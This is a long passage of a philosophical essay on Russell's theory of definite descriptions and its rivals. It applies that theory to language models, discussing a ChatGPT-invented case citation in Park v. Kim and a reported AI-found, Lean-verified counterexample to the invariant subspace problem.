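Russell's main charge was that Strawson had confused the problem of how descriptions work with the problem of how words such as "present", "this" and "here" change what they stand for with the speaker, time and place. Russell called the second problem egocentricity. He said that if he had written "in 1905" in place of "present", Strawson's whole argument would have collapsed. He challenged Strawson to apply his doctrine to "the cube of three is the integer immediately preceding the second perfect number". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors. The second is 28, and three cubed is 27.) His other example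 was "the square-root of minus one is half the square-root of minus four". This example is slightly flawed because minus one has two square roots, so on Russell's own strict account of "the", nothing is *the* square root of minus one.

Russell was right that the two problems are different, but his examples don't settle the dispute. Something does fit "the cube of three", so that example can't show how to treat empty descriptions. A better test would be "The largest prime number is odd", which has an empty description and no egocentric word. Many people will be as reluctant to call that sentence false as they were to call "The present King of France is bald" false, and they will be just as reluctant with "The King of France in 1905 was bald". So the reluctance does not come from the word "present", and Strawson can still use it to support his view.

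Russell thought that whether to call the sentence false was "a mere question of verbal convenience", and he found it convenient to define "false" so that every significant sentence is either true or false. He also doubted that ordinary usage favored Strawson. He imagined a law barring from public office anyone who considered it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. Russell thought people would regard an atheist as "a somewhat shifty character" if he took the post and explained that, on Strawson's theory, he did not consider the statement *false*.

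He also denied that he had been describing what goes on in speakers' minds. If a cleaner accused of theft protests that she "ain't never done no harm to no one", her meaning is clear and may be true, regardless of how her negatives would be read under the rules of Strawson's own grammar. Russell aimed to replace a confused thought with a more accurate one. That protects his theory from Strawson's observations about what people say. But it also weakens his own case, because in 1905 he had relied on such an observation himself when he called the sentence about the bald king "plainly false".

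In the 1970s the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a compromise. He treated presupposing as something speakers do, which need not affect truth values. On this approach, "The King of France is bald" can entail that there is a king, and so be false. The remark is also out of place, because a speaker can sensibly make it only while taking the king's existence for granted.

### Smith's murderer and the man with the martini

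Russell and Strawson both assumed that when nothing fits the description, the speaker cannot have said anything true. Keith Donnellan, an American philosopher, denied this. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), he distinguished two uses of a description, which can occur in the same sentence.

Suppose that people find Smith, a very lovable man, horribly murdered. Someone who has no idea who did it exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane". This is an *attributive* use of the description, since the speaker means whoever murdered Smith. Now suppose that Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock. A spectator says, "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning Jones. This is a *referential* use, since the spectator is directing the audience's attention to a particular man, and "that fellow in the dock" would have done as well.

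If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the person who found the body has not called anyone insane, because nobody fits the description "Smith's murderer". The spectator has still called Jones insane. Jones could complain about the remark, and the spectator could not defend it by saying that Jones had not murdered Smith.

Questions and orders show the same difference. A guest at a party sees an interesting-looking man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even if the glass holds water, the guest has asked about a particular man, and somebody can answer. The chairman of the local Teetotalers Union might ask the same question because he has just heard that a man is drinking a martini at its annual party. If the report is wrong, there is no one he has asked about. Likewise, "Bring me the book on the table" may succeed when the book is beside the table, provided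 the speaker had that book in mind. If the speaker only wants whatever book someone has put on an antique table where nothing should be, the order cannot succeed when there is no book on the table.

Whether a use is referential depends on the speaker's intention on the occasion, not on whether he believes he knows who fits the description. In one of Donnellan's examples, a speaker is sure that Jones is guilty but argues that anyone who killed in that way must be insane. If the killer turns out to be somebody else who is insane, the speaker was right, so his use was not referential. In another, a visitor who wants to see a usurper asks the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" He refers to the usurper, although neither he nor they believe that the man is king.

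Donnellan used the distinction to separate reference from denotation. Someone in 1960 might have studied the views of party leaders and said, "The Republican candidate for president in 1964 will be a conservative." The description denoted Barry Goldwater in Russell's sense, but it would be odd to say that the speaker had been talking about Goldwater without knowing it. In the martini case, the speaker refers to a man whom the description does not denote.

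Reference can still fail, though it takes more than a wrong description. If someone asks whether the man with the walking stick is the professor of history, and the man is actually carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him. If the "man" is a rock, Donnellan thought the speaker had referred to the rock and asked something inappropriate about it. He thought reference might have failed only if nothing was there, just a trick of the light.

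Donnellan concluded that Russell's theory fits the attributive use at best. Strawson set out to explain referring, but his claim that a speaker who uses an empty description says nothing true or false is plausible only when the speaker is *not* referring in Donnellan's sense. Donnellan did not decide whether Russell or Strawson was right about empty descriptions used attributively.

### Kripke's defense of Russell

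Saul Kripke accepted Donnellan's observations but denied that they refute Russell. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), he distinguished *semantic reference*, what the words pick out according to the rules of the speaker's language, from *speaker's reference*, what the speaker means to talk about. His leading example uses a name instead of a description. Two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" one asks, and the other replies, "Raking the leaves." In a sense they are talking about Smith, and if Smith is raking leaves, the answer is correct about him. Nobody concludes that "Jones" is ambiguous or has become a name for Smith.

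Kripke traced the difference to two intentions. The speakers have a general intention to use "Jones" for Jones. They also have a specific intention, on this occasion, to talk about the man over there. They believe that these pick out the same man, and they are wrong. The guest at the party makes the same kind of mistake. His general intention is to use "the man drinking a martini" for whoever fits it, his specific intention is to ask about the man he can see, and the two come apart because of the water. In an attributive use the speaker has only the general intention. (Strictly, a description on Russell's theory does not refer at all, so Kripke let its denotation play the part of semantic reference.)

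Kripke then proposed a test using an imaginary community that stipulates that "the" works exactly as Russell said. A member who mistook a man's water for gin would still say "The man drinking a martini looks happy", and the others would know whom he meant. Kripke thought that this could happen even in a language with no word for "the", whose speakers had to say "Exactly one man over there is drinking a martini, and he looks happy". Referential uses would therefore occur in a language of which Russell's theory is true by stipulation, so finding them in English cannot show that the theory is false of English.

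Donnellan called the sentences "pragmatically ambiguous", meaning that the difference lies in what speakers intend. He did not claim that "the" has two meanings. If the words have only one meaning, Russell may have stated it correctly. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, therefore separates the question of whether Donnellan's cases show that descriptions are ambiguous from whether they show that Russell's theory is false. Kripke's distinction bears on both questions because it explains the cases without adding a second meaning or giving up the one Russell proposed.

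Kripke's distinction between semantic reference and speaker's reference also helps with an example that had puzzled Donnellan. A visitor mistakes a woman's lover for her husband and says, "Her husband is kind to her". Her actual husband is cruel. A listener could naturally reply either "No, he isn't; that man isn't her husband" or "He is kind to her, but he isn't her husband". On Kripke's account, "he" stands for the semantic reference, her husband, in the first reply and for the speaker's reference, her lover, in the second.

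Kripke's test shows that Donnellan's cases are compatible with Russell's theory, but not that the theory is right. Michael Devitt and Marga Reimer have objected that referential uses are too regular for Kripke's treatment. People use "the F" every day to talk about a particular thing they have in mind, usually without any mistake, and such a regular use looks very much like part of the phrase's meaning. Even in Kripke's imaginary community, the practice might in time give "the" a second meaning. Kripke suspected that Russell's theory would ultimately fail, though because of a more ordinary kind of phrase.

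### "The table"

Strawson's example was "The table is covered with books". The uniqueness condition makes this sentence false because the world contains millions of tables. Russell offered his analysis for the strict use of "the", but the loose use is far more common, and a theory that makes nearly all sentences with the loose use false has left out something important.

The usual repair restricts the *domain*, the range of things that the quantifiers cover. People do this with other quantifiers all the time. A parent who comes downstairs and says "Everyone is asleep" means everyone in the house. Let D be the relevant range. Then "The F is G" becomes

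∃x(Dx ∧ Fx ∧ ∀y((Dy ∧ Fy) → y = x) ∧ Gx)

or in words, exactly one thing in D is F, and it is G. If D contains the things in this room, and the room has one table, the sentence can be true. The restriction can also make a description empty. In a room with no table, "The table is wobbly" is false on this version of the theory, although there are plenty of tables next door.

But the words "the table" do not fix D, so something else must. One proposal is that the speaker has left out part of a longer description, such as "the table in this room", but "the table we are sitting at" and "the table I bought last year" may fit the same table equally well. On Russell's theory these descriptions give different propositions, and the speaker may not have had any of them in mind. Another proposal is that the speaker's intention to talk about *that* table fixes D. This is more plausible, but it means that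 the speaker picks out the table first and the description follows, which sounds more like Strawson or Donnellan than Russell.

Defenders of Russell reply that "everyone" raises the same difficulty. It may be just as hard to say which longer phrase the parent had in mind, and nobody concludes that "everyone" names the people in the house. Appealing to referential use doesn't remove the problem either. Someone who finds Smith's body may say "The murderer must be insane" without having a particular person in mind. There are many murderers in the world, so even an attributive use can need a restriction.

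The philosopher David Lewis discussed a harder case for the repair, "The dog got in a fight with another dog". If the range contains only one dog, there is no other dog for it to fight. If it contains both, "the dog" does not fit exactly one thing. Lewis suggested that "the dog" picks out the dog that is most salient in the conversation. A follower of Russell can let the range change mid-sentence or build salience into the description, but both options depend on facts about the conversation that the words do not provide.

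### Descriptions as terms that may be empty

Ordinary logic assumes that every name stands for something. It lets us infer from "a is bald" that something is bald, and from the logical truth "a = a" that something is identical with a. If "the King of France" were a name, we could therefore prove by logic alone that France has a king. Russell avoided this by refusing to treat descriptions as names. Free logic, which Karel Lambert named in 1960 and did much to develop, instead lets us infer "Something is G" from "t is G" only with the extra premise that t exists.

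That makes room for a description as a genuine term. Logicians write ℩xFx for "the F", and Lambert's principle for such terms is

∀y(y = ℩xFx ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ x = y))

which means that any existing thing is the F if and only if it, and nothing else, is F. When nothing is F, or several things are, no existing thing is identical with ℩xFx. The term remains part of the sentence, but it has no referent in the domain.

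The principle does not settle whether "The F is G" is then true. Free logicians have developed three options.

- In *negative* free logic, every simple sentence with an empty term is false. "The King of France is bald" is false, as it was for Russell, and "It is not the case that the King of France is bald" is true.
- In *neutral* free logic, simple sentences with empty terms have no truth value, as Frege and Strawson thought.
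- In *positive* free logic, some of them are true. The usual example is "The King of France is the King of France", which Russell counted as false.

If "The King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, then both halves of "Either the King of France is bald or he is not" lack a truth value, and the whole sentence may lack one too. In 1966, Bas van Fraassen proposed counting a compound sentence as true if it would be true however one filled in the missing values. This sentence would be, so the law of excluded middle still holds.

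The strongest case for free logic comes from mathematics. "1/0" has the same structure as "1/2", and it is natural to treat both as terms and to require a proof that a term has a value before applying general laws to it. On Russell's theory, each is a disguised quantifier with its own scope, so a page of equations has a great deal of structure that the notation does not show. But free logic does not provide a reason to prefer one of the three options for ordinary English.

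Some philosophers doubt that descriptions always carry a commitment to existence. Donnellan noticed that someone unsure whether Charles de Gaulle was king or president might ask "Is de Gaulle the king of France?" without implying that France had a king, whereas "Is the king of France de Gaulle?" does imply it. McGinn goes further in *On Not Denoting*, arguing that many descriptions neither assert nor presuppose existence. He argues that we usually also have names or words like "that" for the people and places we describe, but sometimes a description is our only way to speak of something, and then we don't already assume that it exists.

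### What people say when asked

The argument between Russell and Strawson depended heavily on how such sentences strike people. By 1964 Strawson himself had found one that struck him as simply false, "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France". He suggested that this sentence differs because its *topic*, what it is about, is the exhibition, which exists.

The linguist Peter Lasersohn offered another explanation in 1993. If someone points to an empty chair and says "The king of France is sitting in this chair", one can see that he is wrong without considering whether France has a king. Von Fintel thought it was enough that one could check in principle. "The king of France is on a state visit to Australia this week" seemed false to him, although few people know who is visiting Australia, because one could look through the visitors. But a sentence doesn't seem false merely because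 it mentions something real. He judged "The king of France died in the car accident on the turnpike last night" false, but was uneasy about calling it false that the king "has heard about" the accident, since the facts about an accident include who died in it but not everyone who heard about it. Both linguists held that people can find grounds to reject a sentence even if it has no truth value.

In *Experimenting with the king of France*, Abrusán and Szendrői (2013) tested these ideas on 33 native English speakers, 32 of whom finished. They presented the task as a trivia quiz. Participants saw one sentence at a time and clicked "true", "false" or "can't say". Of the 253 sentences, 88 combined eight empty descriptions, including "the Pope's wife", "the emperor of Canada" and "the coral reefs of Brighton", with eleven kinds of sentence. Most of the rest were simple statements such as "Paul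 McCartney was a member of The Beatles". Here are the average responses, in percent, to eight of the eleven kinds.

| Example | True | Can't say | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The king of France is bald. | 3.1 | 19.1 | 77.8 |
| France has a king, and he is bald. | 1.9 | 9.5 | 88.6 |
| The king of France is married to Carla Bruni. | 2.7 | 4.9 | 92.4 |
| The king of France isn't bald. | 21.3 | 33.9 | 44.9 |
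| The king of France is not on a state visit to Australia this week. | 45.6 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| The king of France is not married to Carla Bruni. | 71.8 | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| The king of France, he did not call Sarkozy last night. | 46.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Sarkozy, he did not call the king of France last night. | 64.9 | 19.5 | 15.7 |

At first sight, the results support Russell. More than three-quarters of the responses to sentences like "The king of France is bald" were "false", and this rate did not differ significantly among the positive sentences. The 19.1 percent for "can't say" may even overstate people's unease, since 9.5 percent gave that answer when the sentence stated that France has a king, which is false on any theory.

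Participants were much more willing to accept the negative sentences when they could check the claim against something real, and even more so when they already knew the answer, as with Carla Bruni, who was married to Nicolas Sarkozy, then the French president. Putting Sarkozy at the front of the sentence also made them more willing to accept it. Each of these differences was statistically significant. They support Lasersohn and von Fintel and, to some extent, Strawson's idea about topics.

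People judged "The king of France isn't bald" false more often than true, although they mostly judged "The king of France is bald" false as well. Russell can explain this through scope, because both sentences are false if "the king of France" has wide scope. But then people must have preferred the narrow-scope reading when the sentence mentioned Carla Bruni, which Russell's theory does not predict. Abrusán and Szendrői found it especially puzzling that "The king of France, he did not call Sarkozy" got more than twice as many "true" responses as "The king of France isn't bald". Moving "the king of France" to the front should favor wide scope, which makes the sentence false.

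Strawson's followers can say that participants clicked "false" to mean "I reject that". The experiment cannot rule this out, because nobody asked the participants what they meant. Abrusán and Szendrői concluded that all the major theories could accommodate the results with extra assumptions about how people check sentences, and that an account like Stalnaker's needed the fewest. In an earlier version (2011), they had argued more firmly for a semantics with only two truth values and a separate, pragmatic presupposition.

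Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Four answered almost as Russell's theory predicts, with "false" for 94.4 percent of the positive sentences and "true" for 83.8 percent of the negative ones. Another seven chose "can't say" for at least three of the eight sentences like "The king of France is bald". These groups are small, but Russell and Strawson may each have reported his own reaction accurately.

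A later data set, *D.3 King of France*, reuses five of the sentence types but allows only the answers "true" and "false", so it cannot show whether anyone would have preferred to give neither. A trivia quiz also does not test Donnellan's claims, because the participants had no speaker who might have had a particular person in mind.

The table below gives the verdict on "The F is G", for a simple predicate G, when nothing is F.

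| Account | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Russell | False |
| Russell, with a restricted domain | False if nothing in the domain is F, even if there are Fs elsewhere |
| Strawson | Neither true nor false |
| Stalnaker | False, and out of place unless the speaker takes it for granted that there is an F |
| Donnellan, attributive use | Not true; he left open whether it is false or neither |
| Donnellan, referential use | The speaker may have said something true of a thing that is not F |
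| Kripke, if Russell's analysis is correct | The sentence is false, though the thing the speaker had in mind may be G |
| Negative free logic | False |
| Neutral free logic | Neither true nor false |
| Positive free logic | True in some cases, such as "The F is the F" |

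## The argument from grammatical form, premise by premise

Russell, Strawson and Donnellan disagreed about what a speaker says with a description that nothing fits. None of them thought that the grammar of a description settles whether anything fits it, and that is enough for a modest argument about machines:

1. A phrase is a denoting phrase because of its form alone.
2. Whether it denotes anything depends on what exists.
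3. So well-formed output does not establish denotation.
4. Fluency is a property of form.
5. So fluent output does not establish denotation.

Here, to *establish* denotation means to guarantee it. The argument would still be sound if a machine's phrases denoted most of the time, and it would apply equally to a fluent person.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 repeats Russell's definition of a technical term he was introducing, so he could hardly be wrong about it. The argument needs only that "the present King of France" has the same grammar whether or not France has a king, which nobody disputes.

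Meinong held that every grammatical definite description stands for an object, though not necessarily one that exists. Someone who shares his view can accept the argument if "denotes" means "stands for something that exists".

Step 2 is clearly right about kings, but some descriptions are empty whatever the world is like. One of Russell's examples was "the even prime other than 2". Schüle quotes an example of Frege's, "the least rapidly convergent series". A convergent series is an endless sum that approaches a definite total. For any such series there is another that approaches its total more slowly, so nothing fits the description. We can work out that these descriptions are empty without looking at the world, but we cannot tell from their grammatical form, because "the even prime other than 3" has the same form as Russell's example and denotes 2.

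Step 3 follows from comparing two phrases with the same grammar. If good grammar guaranteed denotation, they could not differ in whether they denote. But in 1905 "the present King of England" denoted someone and "the present King of France" did not.

Someone could accept this and still think that good grammar is *evidence* of denotation. Whether it is depends on the system. Let D mean that a legal citation is to a real case, and W that the citation is well-formed. Then

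P(D | W) / P(¬D | W) = P(D) / P(¬D) × P(W | D) / P(W | ¬D)

The first fraction on the right gives the odds that the citation is real before anyone considers its form. The second compares how often real and invented citations are well-formed. Suppose that 90 of every 100 citations from some system are real, and that all 100 are well-formed. The odds that a citation is real are 9 to 1, but they come entirely from the system's track record, and the good form adds nothing. If the system garbled half of its invented citations, the odds for a well-formed one would rise to 18 to 1. So good form is worth something as evidence only while a system's inventions are clumsier than its true citations. A system that becomes more fluent without becoming more accurate makes its form less informative. (How often real systems invent references varies a great deal with the system and the task.)

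This also explains why fabricated references fool people. A person who writes out a case name with volume, page, court and year nearly always has the case in front of them, because inventing those details takes effort and is usually pointless. Readers trust citations in this form because their experience with other people has given them good reason to.

Step 4 is true of a sentence or a page. An editor can judge that a passage is grammatical, idiomatic and coherent without finding out whether the people in it ever lived. Step 4 is less obviously true of a long conversation, because a speaker who knew nothing about boats would eventually give an odd answer to a question about them. Keeping up a sensible conversation may therefore be evidence that the speaker has information about the world. But it wouldn't guarantee that any particular phrase the speaker uses denotes, since novelists can write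 fluently at length about people who never existed.

Step 5 does not strictly follow from steps 3 and 4. Grammaticality and fluency are different formal properties, so even if grammar fails to establish denotation, another formal property might establish it. The same method of comparing pairs fills the gap. A biography of Mozart and a biography of an imaginary composer can be equally fluent, but only the first is about someone who existed. The conclusion is therefore true of fluency, but it doesn't extend to every property that a string of symbols can have.

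### Two stronger conclusions

People often take the argument to show more than this, either that a language model's phrases never denote anything or that its sentences are meaningless.

A phrase may denote even if no one has established that it does. When a model prints "the capital of France", the phrase denotes Paris on Russell's definition, because exactly one city fits it. The definition does not mention who or what produced the phrase, so the conclusion that a model's phrases never denote would need a further premise from another theory. The premise might be, for instance, that a phrase denotes only if its producer has perceived the thing or has some other suitable connection with it, and that no model has such a connection.

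*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay from the journal *Critical AI*, comes close to providing one. It traces language models back to the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris developed in 1954. According to this hypothesis, one can infer what a word means from the words near it. In one set of word statistics, the nearest neighbors of "queen" include "princess", "lady" and "Elizabeth", and a program can find them from text alone. The essay concludes that the design of language models excludes referential meaning, and that even their true sentences are true only by accident.

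But an accidentally true sentence is still true, and "The capital of France is on the Seine" could not be true, even by luck, if "the capital of France" denoted nothing. The essay's objection is about knowledge and does not support the idea that the phrases never denote. "By accident" is also too strong. People who knew the capital of France wrote much of the text on which models train, so it is no coincidence that the models give the right answer.

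The argument is further from showing that a model's sentences are meaningless. On Russell's theory a sentence with an empty description is meaningful and usually false. So even if none of a model's descriptions denoted anything, its sentences would still have meaning. One could reach the stronger conclusion by assuming that a phrase can mean only the thing it stands for, but "the King of France" is the standard counterexample. Another possible premise is that words have meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, a view that Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye apply to language models.

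Schüle uses Russell and Frege to interpret a language model's internal representations rather than the sentences it prints. Inside the model, each word is a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. A single list represents nothing by itself and becomes informative only through its position relative to the others. Schüle argues that if meaning is only reference, the representations in a text-only model are meaningless, unless the text somehow gives them reference indirectly. If Frege's sense is also a kind of meaning, the representations may have that kind.

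His case for the second possibility rests on a list of features that Frege ascribed to sense. Different people can share a sense, for example, and the senses of the parts of a sentence determine the sense of the whole. Schüle finds counterparts for most of these in the model's representations. He thinks people may contest one of them, the requirement that whoever grasps a sense must have a command of the language. The resemblances are real, but a sense is a way of presenting a thing, and a list of numbers could share all the structural features without presenting anything.

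Schüle finds that a model does not break sentences down into their logical structure or compare them with the facts, and he thinks that knowledge by description would require both. This is a stricter requirement than Russell set for people. Nobody has to work through the three-clause formula to understand "The King of France is bald", and people compare the sentence with the facts to find out whether it is true, which comes after understanding it. Schüle also likens the way a model represents words through their contexts to Russell's principle that denoting phrases have meaning only within sentences. But Russell did not hold that all meaning depends on context, since he contrasted denoting phrases with "most single words", which he thought were significant on their own account.

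The sentence a model produces is in English, so it could have its English meaning even if nothing inside the model had a sense.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument in this area comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their story, two people are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but it has nothing useful to offer when the other islander invents a coconut catapult and wants advice about it, or later needs help against a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning,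 which they understood as the link between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

Suppose the octopus replies, "Try the largest coconut on your island." If one coconut there is larger than all the others, the description denotes it. The islander, who reads English, can understand the message and find the coconut, even though the octopus has no idea what a coconut is. So even if the story is right about what the octopus has failed to learn, it doesn't show whether the octopus's phrases denote.

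The octopus's failure with the catapult is also a prediction about behavior, that a system trained only on text will be helpless when an unfamiliar topic comes up. This now looks doubtful, at least for mathematics, where in November 2026 an Anthropic model found a construction that had eluded specialists for decades. The prediction might still hold for coconuts and bears, which people have to deal with physically, unlike an infinite-dimensional space.

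### "Matter of Bourguignon"

*Park v. Kim* (2024), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, provides a real example of an empty description from a language model. A lower court had dismissed Minhye Park's lawsuit because she kept disobeying its orders. On appeal, her lawyer, Jae S. Lee, filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions. One was "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc.", which the brief attributed to the Third Department of New York's Appellate Division and dated 2014. The brief placed it at "114 A.D.3d 947", meaning page 947 of volume 114 in the third series of Appellate Division reports.

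The judges could not find *Bourguignon*. On November 20, 2023, they ordered Park to submit a copy, and nine days later Lee replied that she was "unable to furnish" one. She explained that she had wanted authority for applying the minimum wage to an injured worker with no income records for the previous year. After a long search turned up nothing, she asked ChatGPT, which suggested the case. The court said the case "does not exist", upheld the dismissal of Park's suit and referred Lee to its disciplinary panel. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, a blog post from the same day, counted thirteen such cases over the past year.

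The citation works as a description, because it gives a set of conditions that a decision must meet. Let B mean "is a decision that matches the citation". Lee told the court that she had not relied on any specific reasoning from the case, so the following sentence is only an illustration of what a brief might contain: "The decision in *Bourguignon* held that the minimum wage applies to injured workers without income records." Let H stand for the predicate, from "held" onward. On Russell's analysis the sentence means

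∃x(Bx ∧ ∀y(By → y = x) ∧ Hx)

and it implies three things:

- At least one thing is B. This is **false**, because no decision matches the citation.
- At most one thing is B. This is **true**, because nothing is.
- Whatever is B is H. This is **true** in the logician's sense, because there is no matching decision that held anything else.

The whole sentence is therefore false solely because the existence condition fails, whatever New York law provides about injured workers. Lee thought the legal principle was uncontroversial, and she may have been right.

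Suppose the opposing lawyer had replied, "*Bourguignon* did not hold that." If the description has primary occurrence, the reply means that exactly one decision matches the citation and that it did not hold what Lee's side says it held. The reply is then false, and the lawyer has also conceded that the case exists. If the description has secondary occurrence, the reply is true, but a judge could easily take it in the first sense.

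"There is no such case" avoids the ambiguity. The word "such" takes up the conditions in the citation, and the sentence means

¬∃xBx

which is true. No part of the formula stands for a case that has the misfortune not to exist. Lee's own phrase, "this non-existent case", does suggest one, and Meinong would have taken it at face value. On Russell's theory it is a loose way of reporting that she wrote a citation which nothing matches.

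Strawson would agree that "There is no such case" is true, since someone who says it is not trying to refer to a case. He would disagree with Russell about the sentence on the holding. A writer who asserts that sentence presupposes that the decision exists, and since it doesn't, the writer has said nothing true or false. The judges wrote that Lee's brief "presents a false statement of law", which fits Russell's theory better. If Strawson is right, a lawyer in Lee's position might object that she had made no false statement. Strawson's followers have a good reply, which is that citing a case in a brief partly tells the court that the case exists, and that assertion is false on any theory. The judges did not need to choose between the theories. They held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist.

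The episode also counts against the idea that machine-written sentences are meaningless. The judges understood the citation well enough to know what would match it and where to look, which they could not have done with a meaningless string.

### Pointing and being answerable

The Bourguignon case is also the main example in anotherpanacea's essay *Denotation Without Answerability*, which separates the success of a sentence from the position of whatever produced it. According to the essay, a language model's sentences can often refer to the world, but the model can't reliably tell whether they do, and the system can be made to answer for its failures only through a wider arrangement of tools, people and institutions.

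The first answer is based on the idea that conventions and shared practices connect words with things, so a speaker does not have to make the connection personally. A blind person can talk about the cat on the mat, and a lawyer can discuss an opinion she has not fully read. Similarly, a model's sentence can appear in a legal brief as a claim about a case, and the claim is right or wrong depending on what the case contains.

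On this account, a model without tools has no way to correct a sentence against the world before a reader receives it. The essay draws on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the inferential links between sentences from a second relation, which he called picturing. Words are also objects in the world, and in a community that observes and investigates, patterns among words come to match patterns among things. A model inherits the results of other people's observations, but it can predict the next token whether or not there is an actual court opinion named "Bourguignon". Connecting the model to a database of cases provides a way to check, and the essay reports that tools now in use would catch the Bourguignon error.

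Separating pointing from answerability is useful, but the essay ties pointing rather closely to use by emphasizing what happens when somebody uses a model's sentence. Russell's definition doesn't require anyone to use the sentence, so "the capital of France" denotes Paris even in a file that nobody opens.

"Answerability" also covers two things, correction by the facts and responsibility to other people. Lee had the responsibility. As a member of the bar, she had a duty to check her sources and faced discipline for neglecting it, but the citation still reached the court. A program that looks up every citation could have prevented the mistake, even though it has no professional duties. Responsibility gives people a reason to check whether a description is empty, but only checking can show that it is.

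The author also wonders whether an invented citation is a failed attempt to denote or not a case of denotation at all. The answer makes no difference on Russell's theory, because the citation has no denotation either way.

### Where symbols are enough

We check whether a description of a court decision denotes something by consulting records. In mathematics, however, a proof can establish that a description denotes something, and a proof is also an arrangement of symbols.

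We can prove, without observing anything, that the description "the smallest prime number greater than 100" denotes. Some number fits it, because 101 is a prime greater than 100 and any non-empty collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. Only one number fits it, because if a and b are both the smallest, then a is no greater than b and b is no greater than a, so a = b.

A much harder example is the *invariant subspace problem*. It concerns spaces such as ℓ², the set of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. ℓ² is a *Hilbert space*, a space in which lengths and angles make sense. A bounded linear operator on it turns each list into another, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. A *closed subspace* is, roughly, a flat part of the space that passes through zero and has no missing edges.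 It is *invariant* if the operator never moves anything out of it. The whole space and the subspace containing only zero are trivially invariant, and the problem asks whether every such operator has another closed invariant subspace.

For decades mathematicians fluently used the phrase "a bounded operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace" without knowing whether anything fitted it. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 that no such operator exists. Within days someone found a gap in the proof, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the problem for a wider class of spaces, posted a paper with the same conclusion.

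They were wrong. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs such an operator. An internal research model had found the proof on November 14, drawing on a construction from a related OpenAI result that it had read nine days earlier. The proof builds the operator as a limit of simpler ones, which extend operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It then derives a contradiction from the assumption that this operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and the company released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

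Lean checks whether one arrangement of symbols follows from others, which requires no picture of a Hilbert space, and in this case the check establishes that something fits the description. So step 3 is right about good grammar, but another property of form, being a valid formal proof, can establish denotation. It can do so because the rules of proof never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Fluent writing comes with no such rules, and the withdrawn proof of 2013 was presumably fluent too.

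The Lean check showed that the formal statement follows from Lean's three standard axioms. One is an axiom of choice, which supplies a member of any collection known to have one. Another treats equivalent propositions as identical, and the third concerns grouping things that count as the same. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild in which three checking programs accepted the proof. Its 55,855 components contained no gaps and no other axioms. The auditors also confirmed that the checks could fail. One checker rejected the proof when they left out the axiom of choice, and the proof no longer went through when they made the theorem false by deleting the word "closed".

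The result still rests on some assumptions. The axioms have to be acceptable and the checking programs sound, though few mathematicians will worry about either. Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone must still read the formal statement to check that it means what people take it to mean. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress this in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, for mathematicians who want to check their own papers. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine compared the Lean statement with the paper's, and it lists several differences, including a factor of two in one estimate. The auditors traced the definitions back and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, rather than the wider class for which Enflo and Charles Read had settled the question in the 1980s.

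A program can do part of this comparison. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People still have to trust that the Mathlib statement correctly expresses the theorem, which no derivation can establish.

In Lean's Mathlib library, "1/0" is a well-formed term and has the value 0 because the library's designers stipulated it, much as Frege was willing to stipulate a referent for an empty description. Every such term therefore stands for something, but a reader who doesn't know about the stipulation may be wrong about what it is.

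The theorem about operators also shows why Russell required both existence and uniqueness. It proves only existence, and many operators fit. If T has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, neither does 2T, because doubling a list never takes it out of a subspace. On Russell's theory, "the operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace" therefore denotes nothing, even though such operators exist, and a careful mathematician writes "an operator". Russell noted the opposite case in a footnote about the most perfect Being. He thought one could prove formally that there is at most one such Being, but that would not show that there is one.

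The mathematical exception does not help with *Bourguignon*. The axioms of logic and mathematics do not determine what a New York court decided in 2014. One could add a complete list of the court's decisions as premises, derive "There is no such case" from them, and have Lean check every step. But the conclusion would be only as reliable as the list, which someone would have to compile from the court's records.

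## How systems come to produce descriptions, and what they do with empty ones

A program that has a complete list of the things it talks about can make sure a description denotes before printing it. Some early language programs worked this way, starting with an object and then finding words for it. A language model starts with words and has no such list unless someone connects it to one.

### Objects first

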